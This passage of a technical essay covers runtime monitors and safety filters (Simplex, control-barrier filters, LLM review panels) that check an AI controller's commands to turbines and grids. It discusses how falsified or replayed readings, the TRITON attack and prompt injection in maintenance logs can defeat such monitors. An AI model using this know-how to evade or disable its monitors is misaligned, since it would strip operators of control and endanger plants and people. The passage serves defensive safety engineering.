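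In their design, a relay carries out the command without waiting for the monitor. This takes up to 167 milliseconds, and the relay then waits another 500. If the monitor has identified the command as dangerous by then, the relay closes the breaker again. The monitor has 667 milliseconds to finish, so a 200-millisecond calculation is well within the limit. Lin and colleagues chose this design because holding commands back might mean intercepting every normal operation on the grid. But an AI controller's commands would already pass through a monitor. If they arrive every five minutes, an extra 200 milliseconds makes no practical difference, so the monitor could finish the calculation before releasing them.

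### False measurements

The argument for a monitor depends on the monitor receiving accurate measurements of the plant's state in time. Placing it close to the equipment can solve the timing problem, as in the overspeed example, but ensuring that the measurements are accurate is harder.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. While the machines ran outside their normal conditions, it replayed recordings of normal readings, so the displays gave operators no reason to intervene. Lin and colleagues cite it as an example of how false measurements can delay detection of an attack until after the damage.

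A command monitor that relied on the same readings would have failed too. Recorded values are within range and change at a normal rate because they are real measurements from an earlier time, and new timestamps can make them look current. Even if the monitor calculated its prediction correctly, it would start from the wrong state.

A monitor can detect some false readings by checking them against the laws of physics. If an intruder freezes a turbine's speed reading at 12.1 revolutions per minute and the generator then loses its load, the torque equation predicts a speed of about 12.6 half a second later. A monitor that measures the generator's torque separately can detect the difference and stop relying on the speed reading. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to falsify the speed, torque and blade angle together, in a way that fits the equation. A recording of normal operation can't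 respond to a new command, so a monitor could also detect replayed readings by requesting a small, harmless change in torque and checking whether the speed changes as expected.

The turbine maker GE has developed Digital Ghost, a system for power plants that uses this principle. GE says the system compares sensor readings with a model of how the machine behaves, identifies readings that don't fit, and can replace a falsified reading with an estimate so that the plant keeps running. The estimate would come from the model and the remaining sensors, so it could be wrong if an intruder had falsified several readings so that they agreed with one another.

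Another defence is to compare readings taken at different points. Lin and colleagues place a second program in each substation, which reads the sensors directly and reports over an encrypted connection. If its readings differ from those that reached the control centre, something altered the control centre's readings on the way. The program also checks which commands reach the equipment, in case someone changed them after the monitor approved them.

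This design assumes that the sensor readings are correct. Lin and colleagues argue that tampering with many sensors at several substations would be difficult in practice. That is reasonable for a large grid, where each substation's readings must be consistent with its neighbours', but less convincing for a single wind turbine, whose few sensors are all in one place. An ordinary fault can have the same effect as tampering, as at BC Hydro, where one wiring error caused three checks to give wrong results at once.

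The number of checks matters less than the number of independent measurements they use. To detect overspeed, for example, a monitor could have its own speed sensor on the rotor shaft, wired directly to the monitor and separate from the one that the AI and the turbine controller use. An intruder on the network could then falsify every reading the AI receives without changing the one the monitor uses.

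## What the monitor does with a command it refuses

Equipment keeps running after the monitor refuses a command, so something else has to set its target. The monitor can hold the last value, limit the new one, substitute the nearest safe command, switch to fallback control, or ask an operator. Each response can cause harm in the wrong situation, including when the refused command was correct.

### Five responses

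Holding the last value is the simplest response, and it works well if the equipment can safely stay as it is. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a learned agent that protects industrial control systems by changing their configuration from time to time, which gives an intruder a moving target. If a shield refuses a change, the current configuration stays in place for one more interval, and the only consequence is a missed opportunity to change it.

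Refusing a command can harm the grid when a wind farm needs to cut its output quickly. Suppose a power line is carrying more than its limit and an AI controller commands a farm to drop from 60 MW to 20 MW at once. The monitor refuses because it allows changes of at most 10 MW a minute, to protect the turbines. If it then holds the last value, the farm stays at 60 MW and the line keeps heating up.

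Limiting the value would work better here. Output would fall by 10 MW a minute and reach 20 MW after four minutes. But limiting one value can do harm when it must change in step with others. An AI controller might raise a boiler's fuel and air flows together, and if the monitor limits only the air, unburned fuel can collect in the furnace. The monitor should limit both in proportion or refuse both. Limiting can also hide a gross error. A request for 50 MW from a 5 MW turbine is clearly a mistake, but a monitor that reduced the figure to 5 MW would still run the turbine at full power.

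The third response is to look for the nearest safe command. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulated a shield that does this for a power grid. The shield predicts the load on every line one step ahead. If the AI's action would overload a line, the shield searches a small set of prepared actions and picks the safe one that differs from the AI's action in the fewest controls. This keeps most of the AI's proposal. However, the number of changed controls is a poor measure of how much the changes matter, because lowering a generator's output slightly and disconnecting a line that supplies a hospital could each count as one change.

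Switching to fallback control makes sense when the AI itself is suspect, for instance after it has sent several impossible values in a row. The danger is that many sites may switch at the same time. Suppose 40 wind farms are running at 60% of their available power at the grid operator's request, and a faulty update makes the AI send all of them unsafe commands. If each farm's fallback control tracks maximum power instead of keeping the operator's limit, their combined output rises by two-thirds.

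Asking an operator suits slow decisions with large consequences, such as restarting a turbine after maintenance. The turbine loses only some output during the wait, and the operator can phone the technician. Asking is useless after a sudden loss of load, when the blades of the turbine in the earlier example have to start moving within 1.9 seconds.

A monitor can combine responses. With the overloaded line, it could start lowering output by 10 MW a minute and prompt an operator to decide whether to lower it faster. It must also run its checks on any replacement command, because a value that was safe a minute ago may no longer be safe.

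Replacing commands also affects an AI that keeps learning. *BALLAST* warns that if the training record lists the replacement as the AI's own choice, the AI learns that the safe default is bad. The record should pair the AI's original proposal with what happened next.

### The Simplex architecture

Switching to fallback control is the basis of the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1994. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, explain that its inventors wanted to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and switching logic that decides which of the two controls the equipment. The rule is

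u = u<sub>AI</sub> if x⁺ ∈ S, and u = u<sub>b</sub> otherwise,

where u is the command that reaches the equipment, u<sub>AI</sub> the AI's command, u<sub>b</sub> the simple controller's command, x⁺ the state that the AI's command would lead to, and S the set of states from which the simple controller can recover.

The switching logic depends only on which states the simple controller can recover from, so it needs no definition of a good command. A better simple controller enlarges S, which lets the AI operate more freely. If engineers treat fallback control as an afterthought, the monitor will have to intervene early and the plant will lose some of the AI's benefit.

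### Repeated switching and latches

Suppose a turbine's fallback control takes over whenever the rotor reaches 13.3 revolutions per minute and returns control to the AI as soon as the speed drops below that. The AI is still targeting a higher speed, so it accelerates the rotor and loses control again, perhaps several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators. In a turbine, the pitch drives would wear.

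A gap between the two thresholds slows the cycle. If the AI regains control only once the speed has fallen to 12.5 revolutions per minute, and then raises it by 0.2 every second, the turbine reaches the limit again after four seconds. But the cycle continues, because the AI's behaviour has not changed.

A latch prevents repeated switching between the AI and the fallback control. It keeps the fallback control active until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular state of the equipment, or a person's approval. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. For a turbine, engineers might allow two automatic returns to AI control in ten minutes and require a person to approve the next.

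Because of the latch, a false alarm at an unstaffed wind farm may leave the AI disconnected until someone has reviewed the case. How much this matters depends on the fallback control. At the two sites where BCOOLER ran the cooling, latching would have meant losing energy savings of 9% and 13%, but the fallback control would have kept the buildings cool.

### The control-barrier filter

Instead of switching between two controllers, a control-barrier filter changes the AI's command by the smallest amount that keeps the equipment safe. At every step it solves this problem:

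minimise ‖u − u<sub>AI</sub>‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the state of the equipment, such as its speed and temperature.
- u is the command that the filter will send, chosen from those the actuators can carry out.
- u<sub>AI</sub> is the command that the AI requested.
- ‖u − u<sub>AI</sub>‖² is the squared difference between the two commands.
- h(x) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.
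- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes under command u.
- α is a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink.

The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

A turbine with one variable shows how this works. Let N be the rotor speed in revolutions per minute, with a limit of 13.3, so that h = 13.3 − N. To keep the example simple, let the command u be the rotor's acceleration, in revolutions per minute per second. The margin shrinks as fast as the rotor speeds up, so ḣ = −u. Set α to 0.5 per second. The condition becomes

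−u ≥ −0.5 × (13.3 − N), or u ≤ 0.5 × (13.3 − N).

At N = 12.9 the margin is 0.4, so u can be at most 0.2. If the AI requests 0.5, the filter sends 0.2, the permitted value with the smallest squared difference from the request. If the AI requests 0.1, the command passes unchanged. At 13.3, the limit, the filter allows no acceleration. If a gust pushes the rotor to 13.5, u can be at most −0.1, so the filter slows the rotor. If the AI kept requesting 0.5 starting from 12.9, the rotor would approach the limit more and more slowly, and after 4.6 seconds the margin would still be 0.04.

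With α = 2, the filter would allow an acceleration of up to 0.8 at 12.9 revolutions per minute, so the AI's command of 0.5 would pass. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) explains that, in general, higher values of α restrict the controller less but make the filter more short-sighted. A lower α reduces performance somewhat but leaves more time for slow actuators to respond.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for industrial filters: certified compliance with the limits, predictable computing time, and a transparent way to tune them. Filters that work from a precomputed safe set usually intervene only at its edge. Wabersich and colleagues turn such a set into a barrier with one adjustable value, which determines how early the filter intervenes and which a plant engineer can understand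 and test.

Most barrier filters correct the input to the actuator, but an AI controller usually sends a setpoint. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) applies the filter to the setpoint instead. The filter calculates the smallest change to the setpoint that keeps an aircraft within its limits, taking into account how the lower-level controller will respond. The same approach would suit a wind farm, where each turbine's own control loops turn the setpoint into blade angles.

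A barrier filter intervenes more smoothly than Simplex and avoids chatter, but it needs more computing power and, like an explicit monitor, a formula for h. It also follows the AI's commands as closely as it can, so if an intruder has hijacked the AI, the filter may hold the turbine just inside its limit for hours. A monitor should therefore switch to fallback control when the filter has to correct too many commands.

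### What experiments have found

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex system on real hardware. They ran the AI and the safety software on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The AI could send commands to the motors only through the virtual machine that held the monitor and the simple controller.

The first test used a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and motor arm. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller could certainly recover. The monitor switched to the simple controller at 1 and returned control to the neural network once the index fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which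 restored the balance, and the network took over again.

To save time, this monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the state that the next command would cause. Nesti and colleagues say that guaranteeing stability would require this prediction, although omitting it never caused a failure in their tests. The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds, and the longest round trip to the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds. If a reply came too late, the monitor could switch to the simple controller.

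The second test used a rover that drove itself along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. The monitor held the stop until a person acknowledged it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the neural network's speed commands. The monitor limited them near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without stopping.

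The rover also shows how avoiding false alarms can weaken a monitor. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so wide safety zones at the sides would have caused many unnecessary stops. The team made the zones smaller, partly because the network's output never exceeded 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still got through, but a monitor shouldn't depend on the controller it checks working correctly.

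The monitor in *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was a neural network that predicted whether a simulated robot arm's action would break a rule. If it predicted a violation, it adjusted the action slightly towards a safer one. The rules mostly required the arm to complete its task, so a failed task counted as a violation. Violations fell from 18% to 14% when one AI controller inserted a peg into a hole, and from 79% to 71% when it balanced a ball under a stricter rule. The monitor added 1.3 milliseconds to each step on average.

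These gains are modest, and in the same tests a rival repair method cut one controller's success at catching a ball from 100% to 70%, and another's at reaching a point precisely from 71% to 21%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rival method's simple linear model was a poor fit for the arm. A monitor that substitutes commands using a bad model can therefore be worse than no monitor. MORTAR's own prediction model also has to be retrained for each new controller, which removes one of the main advantages of a separate monitor.

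Malik's grid shield had better results, though only in simulation. Over 30 runs of up to 200 steps on a small grid, an AI without the shield kept the grid running for 164 steps on average. With the shield, the average rose to 188 steps, and the average peak load on the busiest line fell from 92% to 89% of its limit. The AI's score rose by about a third, so the shield did not reduce performance here. A third variant, apparently random actions that had passed the shield, lasted only 102 steps on average. The shield prevented the immediate overloads it could predict, but it couldn't plan ahead.

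When Malik deliberately disconnected a line, the AI without the shield failed within 50 steps on average. Adding the shield helped, but it had to intervene often. A two-level AI with the shield survived all 200 steps and needed few interventions. A monitor seems to work best with a controller that is already fairly good, which falls short of making every untrusted AI safe to use.

| Test | Where it ran | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Cost |
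|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rod (Nesti and colleagues) | Hardware | No comparison | Recovered after a push; no violation rate | Round trip of up to 3.98 ms in a 4 ms loop |
| Rover (Nesti and colleagues) | Hardware | No comparison | Stop triggered within 100 ms; no violation rate | Lower speed near walls |
| Robot arm, peg and ball (Wang and colleagues) | Simulation | 18% and 79% violations | 14% and 71% violations | 1.3 ms per step on average |
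| Power grid (Malik) | Simulation | 164 of 200 steps | 188 of 200 steps | None in the AI's score |

Research on learned control of wind farms often protects the turbines in other ways. *WFCRL* (2025), a benchmark for AI that steers turbines into and out of the wind, limits the time each turbine may spend moving and subtracts a penalty for blade loads from the AI's score. Users can adjust the penalty's weight. An AI trained this way may accept a higher load if doing so produces enough extra power, whereas a monitor with a fixed limit would refuse.

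### False refusals

An AI controller that sends one command every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day. If the monitor wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, there are

8,640 × 0.001 = 8.64

false refusals a day, or about nine. One operator can probably cope with that. But a control room that supervises 20 such wind farms gets 173 a day, one every eight minutes. If each takes five minutes to review, they add up to more than 14 hours of work.

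Because destructive commands are rare, most refusals can be false. Suppose one command in a million is destructive. A single farm then receives about three destructive commands a year, while the monitor wrongly refuses about 3,150 safe ones. Only one refusal in a thousand is justified, so an operator who overrides every refusal without checking is right 99.9% of the time, and after a few months many operators would stop checking.

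The monitor makes far fewer false refusals when the AI issues fewer commands. At one command every five minutes, the same error rate gives about two false refusals a week. But errors tend to cluster. A drifting sensor may cause no false refusals for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon, so the monitor should group refusals with the same cause into one alarm.

The makers of the F-16's ground-collision system took false alarms seriously. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because a system that pilots switch off can't prevent any. To find out what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery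 when they felt they had to. Based on the results, an automatic recovery is considered acceptable if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Pilots can turn the system off, and this option made them trust it more. For low flying, they can instead choose a mode with smaller safety margins. Control-room operators may behave differently, since a missed danger seldom threatens their own lives, but they are probably at least as tempted to bypass a troublesome monitor.

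A plant could offer a similar choice by letting an operator override one refused command at a time, under their own login, with protection still active for the next command. This avoids the unprotected period in Lin and colleagues' design, in which the operator turns detection off and on again. Some limits, such as maximum rotor speed, should have no override, while others, such as how fast a farm changes its output, are more a matter of judgement.

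### How much time a person needs

An operator who receives a refusal has to notice it, find out what the command was meant to do, check the readings and decide what to do. If this takes a minute, that is acceptable for an AI that sends a setpoint every five minutes. But if the AI sends a command every ten seconds, six more will have arrived before the operator has dealt with the first.

The plant's state also changes during that minute. At the largest frequency difference that generators have to withstand, the angle between a generator and the grid changes by 24° every second, or four full turns in a minute. The operator's approval is therefore no evidence that the breaker can safely close now. The monitor has to repeat its checks after the approval, and the approval should expire.

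Even a person who recognises the danger immediately may be too slow or have no means to act. When the F-16 student lost consciousness in 2016, his instructor was watching from another aircraft and radioed him to recover when the jet was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The automatic system took over at about the time of the third call.

The monitor should apply a safe response before asking the operator, because an alarm that only waits for an answer leaves the equipment without a decision. If nobody answers, the safe response stays in place.

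### When no safe alternative remains

The third premise in the argument for a monitor is that a safe alternative exists whenever the monitor refuses a command. Engineers can arrange this by having the monitor approve a command only if a backup action would still work afterwards, so that the backup is available at the next refusal. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor that fails to calculate a new backup can follow the last one that passed the check. This holds only if the plant starts in a safe state and the backup equipment works.

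The guarantee also fails if the model leaves something out. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a barrier filter can always find a command that satisfies its condition if the actuators can carry out at least one such command in every state inside the limit. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Zhang, Kazma and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail in a simulated wind-turbine power system. The system must satisfy equations that keep some quantities in balance at every instant, as required by physical laws such as the conservation of energy. A standard filter that ignored these equations started with a safety margin of 0.130 but reached a state in which no command satisfied both its condition and the physical laws. The margin fell to −0.106, beyond the limit.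 A filter that took the equations into account kept the system safe.

The one-variable turbine has the same weakness. If it loses its load at 12.9 rpm, the wind accelerates the rotor by 0.91 rpm per second until the blades move. The filter requires an acceleration of at most 0.2 rpm per second, which no command can achieve. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, turning the blades out of the wind would still keep the rotor at about 14.1 rpm, below the shutdown threshold of 14.5 rpm. The filter can't find this safe alternative, so the monitor needs a separate rule that starts the backup action whenever the filter has no solution.

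Two limits can also combine to rule out every ordinary command. A boiler with too much pressure needs less fuel, but below a minimum fuel flow the flame becomes unstable. If the pressure is still too high at that minimum, no fuel setting is safe except zero. The alternative to the refused command is then a shutdown, which the monitor must be able to start without a command from the AI.

Sometimes no safe command is left. For example, an engineer might reconnect the monitor when the rotor of the same turbine is already turning too fast, at 13.5 revolutions per minute. If the turbine then loses its load, the speed reaches 14.7 revolutions per minute even if the blades respond normally. The monitor can only turn the blades as early as possible and rely on the protection system.

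## Keeping the monitor independent of the AI and of an intruder

If the monitor is disabled, a turbine can fall back on its protection system only if the same cause hasn't disabled that system too. Two components are independent to the extent that no single fault, mistake or intruder can disable both. When one cause disables several layers, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The practical way to look for one is to list everything the layers share.

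The table does this for two devices that could stop an AI controller from driving a rotor too fast. One is a monitor program on the AI's own server. The other is a hard-wired overspeed trip, in which a sensor on the rotor shaft connects to a relay through its own wires. Above a set speed, the relay cuts a circuit, which makes the pitch drives turn the blades out of the wind.

| Shared with the AI controller? | Monitor program on the AI's server | Hard-wired overspeed trip |
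|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes, so one false reading misleads both | No |
| Software | Operating system and libraries | None to share |
| Processor | Yes, so one crash stops both | No |
| Power | Yes | No, if it has its own supply |
| Network | Yes | No connection |
| Credentials | The server's administrator can change both | No login; changes need a visit |
| Maintenance staff | Often | Sometimes |
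| Supplier | Often | Seldom |

The trip does better on every row, but it measures a single quantity and receives no commands, so it can't refuse any. A command monitor needs more information, including the commands, so it needs a connection to the AI. It can still have its own hardware, power supply and sensors, and accept only typed commands over that connection. The system that Nesti and colleagues tested lies in between, because its separate virtual machines shared one chip and a power failure would have stopped both.

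Shared parts are easy to overlook. At BC Hydro, three checks relied on one miswired signal, and at Australia's Callide power station in 2021 a power-supply failure disabled protection as well as control. Sharing a technician can also be a problem, because someone who miscalibrates one speed sensor may make the same mistake on the other. This is a reason to have different people calibrate the two sensors. Both devices in the table also depend on the same pitch drives, so neither helps if the blades can't pitch.

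### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards grade the reliability of protection by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries, whose owners assemble a safety instrumented system (SIS) from parts they buy. For a protective function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function doesn't work when needed.

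| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A level applies to the whole function, from the sensor through the logic to the actuator, so an excellent logic unit can't make up for a valve that sticks. The standards also set requirements for how engineers design and test the equipment, because a good calculated figure doesn't rule out a design error.

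The calculation concerns hidden faults. A stuck relay gives no sign of trouble until somebody tests it or the rotor runs too fast. Suppose such faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test the trip every T hours. The chance that a hidden fault is present rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so on average

PFD ≈ λT/2.

If λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour (one fault in 57 years) and technicians test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0088. This is within SIL 2, though close to its upper limit. If a company has 100 turbines and each needs its trip once a year, it should expect a trip to fail about every 14 months.

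IEC 61508 may rate a command monitor on a different scale, because it uses dangerous failures per hour for any function that a plant needs more than once a year. In the earlier example of an AI that sends a command every ten seconds, about three destructive commands a year reached the monitor. A rate of 2×10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour reaches only SIL 1.

### What a second channel adds

Suppose engineers add a second overspeed trip, and either one can stop the turbine. If the two never failed from the same cause, overspeed protection would be lost only when both had separate hidden faults at the same time. The average probability of this is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than the probability of failure with one trip alone.

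In practice some faults affect both channels, such as a bad batch of relays or water in a shared cabinet. If β is the share of faults that do this, then

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β at 5%, meaning one fault in twenty has a shared cause, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.00044, for a total of 0.00053. Shared causes therefore account for 83% of the remaining risk.

| Arrangement | Risk from separate faults | Risk from shared faults | Total PFD |
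|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | None | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 0.00009 | 0.00044 | 0.00053 |
| Three channels, 5% shared | 0.000001 | 0.00044 | 0.00044 |
| Two channels, 5% shared, tests every six months | 0.00002 | 0.00022 | 0.00024 |
| Two channels, 1% shared | 0.00010 | 0.00009 | 0.00019 |

A third identical channel barely helps, because it would have the same shared faults. Testing twice a year cuts the total by more than half, and reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% cuts it by almost two-thirds. An owner would probably do better to spend the money for a third channel on separating the existing two. The 5% is an assumption. Engineers usually estimate β by scoring how well they have separated the channels, so the second digit of these totals is not reliable.

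### Why the figures don't cover an intruder

The formulas describe faults that occur at random. An intruder can wait for a strong wind, then disable both channels in the same minute. The probability of losing both is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first).

If a random fault disables one of two well-separated channels, the other is unlikely to fail too. But if both channels accept the same password, an intruder who has it and defeats the first can almost certainly defeat the second, so the second adds almost no protection. The probability that an intruder defeats the first channel can't be estimated from a steady failure rate, because intruders change their methods. Yearly tests don't solve the problem, since a program that an intruder has altered may still respond correctly to a simulated overspeed.

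A good safety integrity level (SIL) is weak evidence that a controller is secure. Schneider Electric's *Tricon* describes a safety controller with triple redundancy, which the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has certified for uses up to SIL 3. Schneider Electric claims more than a billion operating hours without a failure on demand. Intruders still took control of controllers from this product line in 2017. Security has its own standard, IEC 62443, which divides a plant's network into zones with controlled connections between them. Schneider Electric advises owners to use it together with IEC 61511.

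### The TRITON attack

The 2017 attack used the TRITON malware against the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a refinery outside the United States. Hart Energy notes that earlier accounts identified the refinery as the Petro Rabigh complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The US government attributes TRITON to a Russian state research institute. In March 2022 it unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees, but the charges remain allegations.

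The refinery's safety controllers monitored processes such as burner management and sulphur recovery. Dark Reading reports that a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the intruders designed TRITON to stop the safety system from working while the system appeared to operate normally.

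The plant stopped safely because TRITON had bugs. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that these bugs caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that investigators linked the shutdown to the application code in the controllers' redundant units. The indictment lists two emergency shutdowns, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The intruders later got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

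The controllers failed safely, because an internal fault led to a stop rather than continued operation without protection. A command monitor can do the same by storing its program in two places, comparing the copies regularly, and handing over to fallback control if they differ. But the case doesn't show that a safety system can withstand an intruder, because with better-written malware the plant might have kept running without working protection until the next emergency.

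It also doesn't show that TRITON alone would have caused an explosion. ICS-CERT, a US government team, points out that a safety system doesn't directly control the process (quoted in Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2017). Disabling it won't disrupt a plant that is running normally, but could be very damaging if combined with an attack on the process itself. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that mechanical protection, such as a relief valve, may also limit the damage.

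An AI controller makes it easier for an intruder to make the process misbehave while its safeguards are disabled. Hijacking the AI achieves the first part, so the intruder then only has to disable the monitor and the protection system. If all three share a network and a password, one break-in may be enough to compromise them all.

CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, relays a report from the security company FireEye that the group behind TRITON also broke into a second site. The intruders had allegedly been in that site's networks for almost a year before they reached the computer that engineers use to program the safety system. That leaves time to detect an intruder if someone is monitoring the networks.

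### What standards say about AI and safety functions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. The ISO/IEC report notes that established functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements.

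TR 5469 classifies AI by how it relates to a safety function:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only while developing the safety system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI can't affect the safety function, because engineers have separated it sufficiently and limited its behaviour.

It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models mostly fall into Class II or III. Class III technology therefore has no accepted route to approval at Levels A to C, but at Level D engineers can apply existing safety concepts to any class. Level D is also the only level that allows an AI to keep learning during operation.

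This strongly supports the idea behind a command monitor, since it lets engineers use an AI they can't verify if they separate it well enough. But Level D is hard to reach. In TR 5469, an example of Level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an AI that sets a turbine's rotor speed can do this. If the AI keeps the rotor so close to the limit that the trip has to act ten times as often, the trip will also fail ten times as often, because its chance of failing each time is the same.

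A monitor could move the AI to Level D by keeping it well away from the limit. The plant's safety would then depend on the monitor, so the monitor would have to meet an integrity level of its own, and owners couldn't treat it as ordinary software.

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which goes further than TR 5469 by setting requirements. It has three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. The German standards body lists it in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* as a project that began in February 2025.
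- Part 2 gives guidance. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* presents it as a proposal for new work.
- Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* appears in the catalogue as a project registered in May 2024.

These entries describe early stages of the work, which may have advanced since. The scope of Part 1 includes using a non-AI safety function to keep an AI system safe, and a command monitor with fixed rules is such a function. Once Part 1 is published, owners may be able to certify a monitor against it.

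US nuclear rules adopt an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a reactor's safety systems to be independent of other systems, so that a failure elsewhere can't stop them from working. An AI controller would count as one of those other systems. Using AI inside the safety system would be much harder to justify, because its designers would have to demonstrate how it behaves in every relevant condition.

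Slides on the Tricon controller, filed with the US nuclear regulator (NRC), give an example of such separation. They describe the supplier's design, not a ruling by the regulator, and do not address AI. Optical connections isolate the controller electrically. Outside systems can't request data from its safety processor, which sends out a fixed set of values every cycle. Outside systems can write only to points that engineers have assigned in advance, and the values must be in the right format and within a given range. A command monitor could apply the same restrictions to commands from an AI controller.

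### A second AI model as the monitor

Fixed rules catch only the dangers engineers thought of. A language model could read the maintenance log, the weather forecast and the AI controller's stated reasons, and might detect a danger that no rule covers. But it may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested this with 500 invented changes to cloud computing systems, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall. They compared four kinds of check on the cases with a clear answer:

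| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| AI model that checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than a single model, so extra votes help little if the voters make the same mistakes. The mixed panel had two, four or seven members, depending on the risk. They came from only four models, so some members of the largest panel used the same one. Each member had a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles could veto a change. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 6.9% when He and Yu removed the requirement for diversity, and reached 8.4% in a simulation in which the models' errors coincided completely.

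The fixed rules' poor result doesn't directly apply to a turbine. The rules had access only to the formal request and its labels, so they couldn't detect that a backup was the last usable copy. A turbine's monitor reads the plant's state, and physical limits are easier to write down than the purpose of a backup. The same researchers, He and Yu, also wrote both the test cases and the rules, and they state that they didn't test safety-critical physical equipment.

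*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that predict the consequences of actions, similarly concludes that the value of one model's evaluation of another depends on how independent the two are, and that shared data can make both fail together. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware. It also mentions training a simpler network on the main model's output to judge how reliable that output is. This may work for some purposes, but a monitor that learns from the controller could also learn its errors.

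The other weakness is manipulation, since a prompt injection in a maintenance log could mislead the AI controller and its monitor at once. This is among the threats that He and Yu list, and they limit the damage by giving the models no power to carry out changes. A conventional program checks the votes and signatures before any change is made, so even their design relies on fixed logic for the final step.

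AI monitors are also slow. The mixed panel took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. That is fast enough to review a farm's power setpoint every five minutes, but too slow to protect the rotor in the earlier example, where only 1.9 seconds were available in total.

An AI model probably works best as a second reviewer that can refuse commands but can't approve any that the fixed rules have refused. A manipulated reviewer then can't let a destructive command through. It can still block good commands, so it should not be able to block emergency stops or the grid operator's limits. Adding the reviewer would also increase false refusals. At the rates in He and Yu's test, the fixed rules and the panel together could wrongly refuse up to 5.2% of safe commands, or about 15 a day for an AI that sends one every five minutes.

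### Who can change the monitor

The fourth premise in the argument for a monitor is that neither the AI nor an intruder can bypass it. Engineers can come close to ensuring this for the AI alone by giving the AI no login on the monitor's hardware and no route to the actuators except through the monitor. They can test this by switching the monitor off and having the AI controller send a harmless command by every route it has. If a setpoint changes, they have found a bypass.

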